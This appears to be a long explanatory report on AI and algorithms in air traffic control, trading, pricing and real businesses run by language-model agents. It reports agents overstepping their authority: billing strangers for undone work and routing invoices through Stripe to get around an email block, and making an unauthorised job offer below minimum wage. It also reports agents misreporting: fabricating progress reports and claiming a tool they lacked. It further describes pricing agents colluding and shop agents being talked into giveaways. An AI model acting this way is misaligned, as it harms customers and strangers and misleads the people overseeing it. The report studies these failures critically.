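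General-purpose language models could in principle handle the radio conversations that Hawk and Falcon skip. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by giving them the pilot's side of a real flight around San Francisco Bay and having them reply as the controller. The models sounded like controllers but often got the content wrong, and their mistakes built up. In one example, a model that had repeatedly answered "Roger" failed to pass the aircraft on to the next airport's controllers. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's words, it named the right airport and radio frequency. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better. But the test measured only conversation, so a model could pass it without being able to keep two aircraft apart.

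The AI tools now reaching real air traffic leave the job of keeping aircraft apart to people. In September 2026 the US government unveiled SMART, an $875 million system that recommends routes and schedules to the managers who oversee traffic across the country. It will start with a pilot at three airports around Washington, D.C. The head of the company building it told KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that "the machine never makes a decision" and that controllers will still keep aircraft apart.

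Britain also plans a trial on real flights, separate from Bluebird. In Operation Blue Skies, AI will suggest small altitude changes to avoid creating contrails, the trails of ice cloud that contribute to global warming. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* gives a schedule of about 20 to 40 test days in each of the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, when traffic is light. Any change will go through the usual air traffic control channels.

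## Trading and pricing algorithms in live markets

Nobody is responsible for a whole stock market in the way an air traffic controller is responsible for every aircraft in a sector. Thousands of programs buy and sell for different owners, and the price depends on what all of them do. Most of these programs are built for a narrow task. Similar ones set prices for petrol stations and online shops, where two programs can end up keeping prices high even though nobody programmed them to.

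### The exchange, the traders and the regulator

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book. Suppose the lowest offers to sell a share are 100 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.03, and someone orders 150 at whatever price is available. The exchange's software sells the buyer 100 at $10.02 and 50 at $10.03. If two offers have the same price, the earlier one is usually filled first. The software has almost no discretion, like the solver that clears California's electricity market. If the only offer left is at $100,000 a share, it will fill the buyer's order at that price.

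Traders' algorithms decide which orders to send. Some split a large sale an investor has already decided to make into smaller orders. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the gap between the two prices. Arbitrage programs buy in one market and sell something nearly identical in another when the prices diverge. High-frequency traders do some of these jobs within milliseconds and try to hold little at any moment.

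Regulators set limits on both exchanges and traders, such as when trading must stop and which checks a broker must make before sending an order. The traders' programs therefore trade in a market that exchanges and regulators govern through fixed rules.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the best-known failure of a market where algorithms trade. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes a day that began badly because of the Greek debt crisis. Much of the trouble was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The value of orders to buy it fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

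At 2:32 the asset manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. People decided to sell and set an algorithm to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale, which combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

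The algorithm's sales target was about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, which was used as a measure of how much the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next would be about 1,800. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, even though no new buyer had arrived.

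| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sale begins. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain. The exchange automatically halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
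| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The sale ends while prices are rising fast |

Meanwhile, arbitrage programs had carried the fall into the stock market by buying E-minis and selling shares. At about 2:45, many market makers' systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far. The pauses were meant to give people time to check whether the data were wrong or a disaster had happened, and many firms then cut back their offers to trade or withdrew. These safeguards protected individual firms but reduced liquidity when the market was already short of it, much as relays in the Iberian blackout protected power plants by disconnecting them when the grid needed them to hold the voltage down.

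Some of the remaining offers were placeholders that market makers had posted at absurd prices only because the rules required them to quote something. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Over 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled these trades after the market closed.

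### The dispute over causes

CFTC and SEC staff blamed the large sale and its interaction with other algorithms in a nervous market. But the order accounted for only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and investigators have proposed other causes.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could reach them. A 2017 version of the paper adds that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. Their programs apparently kept trading as they did every day, which was harmful in those conditions.

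In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which is misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's sell orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million that day and made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders. The program changed these orders more than 81,000 times to keep them away from the current price.

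His admission establishes that he manipulated the market, but the crash might still have happened without him. In a separate study also called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They concede that nobody can rule out that another program reacted to his orders, because the traders' algorithms are not public.

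Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in the arbitrage that normally connects markets also contributed. Without that arbitrage, a seller in one market could find only the buyers already there. One of the two researchers wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that "we still don't understand the true cause". The large sale is the best-supported trigger, but it set off a crash only because buyers were already scarce and other programs amplified its effect.

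### Knight Capital's faulty update

On 1 August 2012, software failed at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician forgot to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which was still on that server.

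Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the full amount. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending small orders after the full amounts had been traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, and investors had to rescue it.

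Knight's staff tried to undo the update by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Rollback is useful in cloud services, but here it made the fault worse because the staff had misidentified the cause. They also could not take back the trades, because each one had a counterparty. The exchanges had matched every order correctly, but Knight lacked a safeguard that would cut off its orders when the firm's total position exceeded a limit.

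### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far. American rules now halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate price bands prevent a single share from trading at prices too far from its recent average, so a share like Accenture could no longer fall from $40 to a cent in three minutes.

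Halting trading makes sense if the price has fallen because buyers are temporarily missing. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, since a pause stops the race to sell first and gives slower buyers time to place orders. But if the price has fallen because of real news, a halt only delays the rest of the fall, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts.

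The five-second trading halt in 2010 is often cited as proof that pauses work, because the recovery followed almost immediately. Aldrich and colleagues point out that a data system began labelling late trade reports at nearly the same moment. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices as if they were current. The labelling began once the delay reached 90 seconds, and prices recovered just afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The two explanations are compatible if the halt gave the data system time to catch up.

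A circuit breaker that pauses one market can also harm related ones. On 24 August 2015, American price bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrage programs could not calculate what a basket was worth while some of its shares were halted, so they did not trade the funds, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

### How two pricing programs can learn to keep prices high

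If a shop raises its prices, a rival may undercut it. Companies can avoid this by agreeing on prices, which is illegal in most countries. Economists have found that pricing programs can reach a similar result without any agreement. These programs often use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

The program keeps a table of numbers. Each number, Q(*s*, *a*), estimates the total future profit from choosing price *a* in situation *s* and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After every period it updates the number for the price it has just charged:

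Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and "max" is the highest number in the table for that situation. α sets how far one result shifts the old estimate, and δ sets the weight given to later profit. If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 30, the highest number for the new situation is 120, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (30 + 0.95 × 120) = 104.4. The program usually charges the price with the highest number, but sometimes tries another at random.

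Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each sold a slightly different product that cost 1 to make, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, give the formula for customer demand, from which one can calculate what each firm earns in a period:

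| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the monopoly price | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66 while B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Firm A gains about 7 by cutting its price below the monopoly level. If B responds by charging 1.47 for even one period and A has to match it, A loses about 11, more than it gained. A program that remembers the last prices can learn to answer a low price with a low price. Its rival's cuts then earn poor profits, which lowers the values for cutting in the rival's table. The programs do this without exchanging messages or containing any instruction to cooperate.

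In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pairs of pricing programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over competition. With four firms, the figure was 56%. The researchers also forced one program to cut its price after training. The other cut its own price in response, and both returned to the old level over the next few periods. This is strong evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, rather than keeping prices high only because they had stopped experimenting too early.

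### Petrol stations and the objection about training time

In one typical experiment, the pricing programs needed an average of about 850,000 periods to settle. A firm that changed its price every five minutes would need eight years to run that many periods, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Meanwhile, the firm would lose money on random prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that competitors might also exploit such a program. Both firms in the experiment used the same algorithm, which real rivals may not do.

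One reply is that a firm could train its program in a simulator, as engineers did with the controller at the Japanese chemical plant, though a program that has learned to cooperate with a simulated copy of itself may do badly against a real competitor. A better reply comes from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) examines German petrol stations, which had to report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available there in about 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

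Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, because better demand forecasts should also have helped stations without a rival. Stations may have adopted the software because they already expected higher margins, so the researchers used decisions made at each brand's headquarters to account for this.

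Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. That delay fits programs that learn slowly, but it also fits station managers who gradually found better settings. Nobody outside the firms saw the software's rules, so the study is good evidence that algorithmic pricing can raise prices in practice but weaker evidence that the programs learned to do so on their own.

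### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues put language models in the same simulated market. These models need no practice in the market, which removes much of the objection about training. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and left notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a program.

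The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either instruction without intending to collude, so a ban on instructions to collude would not cover them.

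To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. They found 239 in more than 88,000 sentences, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. They then returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, and let the run continue. The agent set substantially higher prices. Such a sentence can therefore raise prices, but the agents rarely wrote one, so these warnings may explain only part of why prices stayed high.

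The results held when the two firms used different pricing agents, when demand was noisy and when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4. In a study by other researchers, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the markets between them. All this evidence comes from simulated markets with a few firms and no new competitors. In a real market, high margins would attract cheaper rivals, and a shop's owner can set minimum and maximum prices. The experiments show that collusive prices can arise without long training, but they don't measure how often this happens in shops.

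Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, and two programs that merely react to each other's prices have not obviously made one. Companies may still struggle to use that as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu already face this legal question because they have begun using generative AI for pricing.

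### Whether general-purpose models trade well

A model that keeps prices high in a two-firm market can still be poor at trading shares, because there it has to predict better than thousands of competitors. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models trade by replaying the American stock market from 3 March to 30 June 2025, after their training data ended. Each model started with an imaginary $100,000. On each of 82 trading days, it received prices, news and company data for 20 large companies and decided what to buy, sell or hold. The baseline split the money equally between the 20 stocks on the first day and held them.

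The baseline earned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, although Chen and colleagues say in their summary that most models struggled to beat the baseline. The best model earned 2.5%, GPT-5 earned 0.3%, and the worst model lost 2.8%.

These differences are too small and the period too short to show skill. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and Kimi-K2's return averaged 1.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. They report GPT-OSS-120B's return on the 20 stocks as −0.9%, −0.4% and −1.2% in different parts of the paper. The test also left out trading costs. If a model traded $25,000 of shares a day at a cost of 0.1%, it would pay about $2,050 over the 82 days, roughly the best model's entire lead over the baseline.

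The models' results also depended on the direction of the market. In a separate comparison, all of them did worse than the baseline from January to April 2025, when prices fell, and better than it from May to August, when prices rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first, so an investor who had seen only the second period might have overestimated it.

Results were even more extreme in Alpha Arena, a live test with real money that the start-up Nof1 ran for about two weeks in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Bitcoin, the baseline, ended close to where it had started. Each model had only one run and could trade with borrowed money, which magnifies luck as well as skill, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. But four of the six lost 30% or more,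 which is a good reason not to let one trade a large account unsupervised.

The models in both tests are now old. Newer ones may trade better, but they would also face competitors using newer models. A trader profits only from opportunities that others have missed, whereas a cooling controller that improves by 10% saves energy regardless of what other buildings do.

### What central banks and regulators expect

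In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the concern in *Financial Stability in Focus* that if many traders relied on the same few models, they might all sell at once. It also considered whether a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it. The second concern resembles the pricing experiments, where the harmful strategy was the one that earned the most. Fish and colleagues cite research in which Q-learning programs trading in simulated markets sustained higher profits than competition would allow.

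In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed ways for authorities to monitor how far financial firms depend on a small number of AI suppliers. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests that simulate an AI-driven market shock.

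These warnings are about what could happen, and none identifies a crash caused by language-model agents. StockBench slightly supports the concern about similar behaviour, since models from several companies all fell behind in the same falling market and got ahead in the same rising one. A stress test could examine this directly by giving many firms' agents the same bad news and counting how many try to sell. Predicting what happens next would be harder, because each agent would then react to the price that the others had moved, as the programs did in 2010.

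## An AI agent in charge of a real business

Trading shares is a narrower job than running even a small shop. A shopkeeper has to find suppliers, set prices, answer complaints, manage staff and obey the law. Since 2025, a few companies have given this kind of job to language-model agents, with real money and real customers. The agents could do many of the individual tasks, but most of the businesses lost money, and people did much of the work.

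### Project Vend's first phase

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to reply to customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on the messaging app Slack.

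People did the physical work, with Andon Labs' staff restocking the shelves when Claudius asked. The staff also acted as Claudius's wholesaler without telling it, and its email tool could not send real emails. The trial therefore tested Claudius's decisions in a real shop, but not its ability to deal with independent suppliers.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After someone jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other employees wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's worst loss came from buying a lot of cubes that it then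 priced below what it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. When one pointed out that a 25% discount for employees made little sense if 99% of customers were employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

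On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It stopped claiming to be a person after recording an invented meeting in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. One episode isn't enough to tell how common such failures are, but a shop run by a single agent depends on its customers to notice them.

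### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports much better results. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed several things:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Not measured separately |
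| Required checks of price and delivery time before each quote | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| An AI "chief executive" | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits |
| A second agent selling custom merchandise | A decent profit on many products |

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to research both before answering, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people identifying the steps the agent kept skipping and writing procedures that required them.

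The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Replacing discounts with refunds can also be expensive. If an item costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, a 20% discount reduces the profit from $4 to $2, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item turns it into a loss of $6. Anthropic concedes that the business may have begun making money despite its chief executive. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

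The merchandise agent did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job. Adding agents seems to help much more when they divide the work than when one copy of a model supervises another.

How much the newer models contributed is unclear. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months and had no unchanged shop for comparison, whereas the cooling trials alternated controllers from day to day. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. A better test would give the old model the new tools and procedures and send it the same requests as the new one. It is also unclear whether the published profits include the cost of running the models, which was a large expense in Andon Labs' later businesses.

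### Customers who manipulate the agent

An agent that deals well with honest customers can still be easy to cheat. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where people usually tried to fool the agents several times a day. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying, so he got almost $49,000 of credit for free. The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It cancelled orders from this promotion after someone questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. By the time of the report, none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

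Customers did this without hacking anything. They kept talking until the agent agreed. As with the gap in Ashby's table, a customer who finds one weakness can use it every time, so a week of profitable sales to ordinary customers is little evidence of how an agent will cope with a determined cheat.

Some mistakes involved the law. In Project Vend's second phase, an engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know that either, but Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is harder to excuse. It offered the person who reported the theft a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

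The agents were also confused about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee called Mihir suggested one, and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Seymour Cash. At another site, an agent created its own board of directors and made a customer its chairman. In the terms used for Ashby's regulator, these agents were supposed to operate a shop while its owners governed it, but they let customers take over some of the governing, which could let those customers change the shop's rules instead of haggling over discounts.

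Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and interviewed and hired the staff.

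After about five months, the shop had just over $60,000 of its budget left and had taken in around $20,000, about as much as the AI had cost, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The real loss was probably larger than the $40,000 drop in the budget. Rent is about $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and Good Morning America reported in April that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock. Together with the $20,000 for AI, these costs come to $72,500 before wages. The drop in the budget and the revenue would cover only $60,000 of that, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately.

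Luna made odd purchases and priced some goods badly. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor, and it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. A human manager who was away would normally have left someone able to work the till. The doctors then spent about two weeks arranging to buy mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

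Luna's handling of staff shows how much the results of an AI-run business can depend on human intervention. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so the lateness went on for months. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

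A newer model did not obviously fix this. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned of being half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. The company legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, which protects them from Luna's mistakes but also means Luna has never had to meet an employer's full responsibilities.

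In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and that it asked a human "Board" for help when tools broke or it had doubts about strategy. This account is plausible but weak evidence, because another Andon Labs agent, running on GPT-5, described in detail an Amazon ordering tool it did not have and stood by the claim when a founder challenged it. A log of every human intervention would be far more informative than an agent's own account.

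### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona set the business up well. It worked through the lease, registrations and permits, hired two baristas, and sold a customer 300 free-coffee vouchers for $952. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that revenue passed $4,000 in the first fourteen days.

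Running the café from day to day went much worse. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

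By June, Mona had 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 (about $28,000) it started with, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). This early loss doesn't prove bad management, because new cafés often spend heavily before they earn much, and the lease required a $13,000 deposit.

The results in November are harder to explain away. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, model fees matched or exceeded the café's revenue. By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. But according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food since the summer because some went unsold. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and people who came in for lunch walked out.

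A café can make money on food even if it throws some away. If it buys ten buns at 12 kronor each and sells six at 35, it earns 210 − 120 = 90 kronor despite wasting four, and some of those six customers will also buy coffee. Cutting waste to zero gives up both the profit on the buns and the extra coffee sales. Engineers had written limits to keep the cooling controllers from making this kind of mistake, but nobody had written a rule that a café must sell food, and Mona apparently lacked the judgement to see that without being told.

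### Bottleneck Labs' shorter trials

Bottleneck Labs, another small company, gave its agents much less time and help. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to run a live iPhone app with 61 users. The agent started with $350, a computer, an email account and an instruction to grow the business "as much as possible, now". It ended with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue.

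The agent handled the app's code well but could not find a way to advertise. Websites blocked it as a bot, and its logins to advertising services failed. It then spent $99.50 on 50 testers and offered them an incentive to pay for the app, in effect paying people to be customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The set-up was partly to blame. For example, the tool for issuing payment cards was broken, and the agent lost three hours to a computer crash.

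In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to "make as much money as you can, starting now". The models sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, but no real customer paid. They spent about $360 of the money they were given, while the fees for running them came to around $2,800. Almost all of them chose to pause for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

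Two of the agents invoiced strangers for work that nobody had ordered and the agents had not done. Qwen 3.8 had been emailing people free reviews of their software until email providers blocked it. To get past the block, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices directly to customers, and sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale, for $81, after collecting the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sending them adverts. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided all the invoices.

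The lack of revenue is weak evidence about whether an AI can run a company, because few people could start a business with $300 and no reputation and be paid within three days. Each model also had only one reported run, and the instructions rewarded haste. The invoices are more informative, because a decent manager would know immediately, without being warned, not to bill strangers. They show that some recent models will break ordinary business norms under pressure, but not how often those models would do so with a sensible deadline. Bottleneck Labs has published the agents' full logs, so others can check its account.

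### Would a person have done better?

Nobody gave human managers the same shop, budget and time, so these trials cannot show whether the management or the business itself was at fault. Andon Market might have lost money under any manager. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the gift shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. Publicity also brings in curious visitors, who may have raised early sales above what an ordinary shop would make.

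But many of the failures had nothing to do with whether the business was a good one. A competent person would remember last week's bread order, follow their own attendance policy and refuse to sell a car for a dollar. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told Good Morning America that Luna could do the basic tasks individually but that making a profit might need "something more strategic". Mona's results at the café fit his view. It did best with a list of separate tasks and worst when it had to balance a menu, a budget and its customers for months.

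The journalist Evan Ratliff had a similar result when he founded HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely by AI agents. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the agents produced a working prototype of an app within three months when he gave them a lot of structure, but generally stopped working unless he kept prompting them. They also fabricated progress reports, which then stayed in their memories as facts. The company had earned nothing by May 2026.

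A better test would give similar shops to agents and to human managers, charge every cost to the shop, and publish a log of each time a person intervened. It would need to run for at least a year to cover slow seasons and staff turnover. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others (Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). More businesses would at least make the results depend less on one gift shop and one café, provided the owners publish full accounts.

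## AI agents in charge of simulated companies

Andon Labs had only one gift shop and one café, so it could not tell whether poor results came from bad management or a bad business. In a simulation, researchers can give the same company to a dozen managers, run it several times with each, and simulate a year of trading without risking real money. How well the results apply to real companies depends on how closely the simulator's rules resemble those of a real market.

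### How CEO-Bench works

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts language-model agents in charge of NovaMind, a simulated company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. Dai, Peng and colleagues have a different benchmark, also called *CEO-BENCH*, about dividing money between business units.

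Each simulated week, the agent can take any number of actions with 34 tools. It sets prices, buys advertising and server capacity, pays for product development and customer support, and negotiates with large customers. It can also search a company database of 19 tables and write programs to analyse them.

The customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and needs. Each customer has a minimum quality they will accept at a given price and subscribes if the product seems better than that. Every 30 days, when the bill is due, the customer checks again and leaves if no plan is good enough.

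The agent cannot see these minimums or how satisfied customers are, so it has to work them out from cancellations, support requests and complaints on a simulated social network. On day 231 of its best run, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that sorted customers by plan and sign-up date. Only 3% of the early customers on one plan had cancelled at their latest bill, while another group of 10,613 customers had all left. The agent used these rates to forecast the next week's income.

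The market also keeps changing. Competitors release better products, which raises the quality customers expect. They copy improvements to NovaMind's whole product more readily than improvements aimed at a single customer group. Demand rises and falls with the economic cycle, and the agent receives economic figures only after a delay.

### The cash equation and a price cut

NovaMind receives cash each day from subscriptions and adverts inside the product, and spends it on server capacity, the computing that customers use, support, development, advertising, sales leads and research. The daily balance is easy to calculate, but a decision about one item changes the others weeks later.

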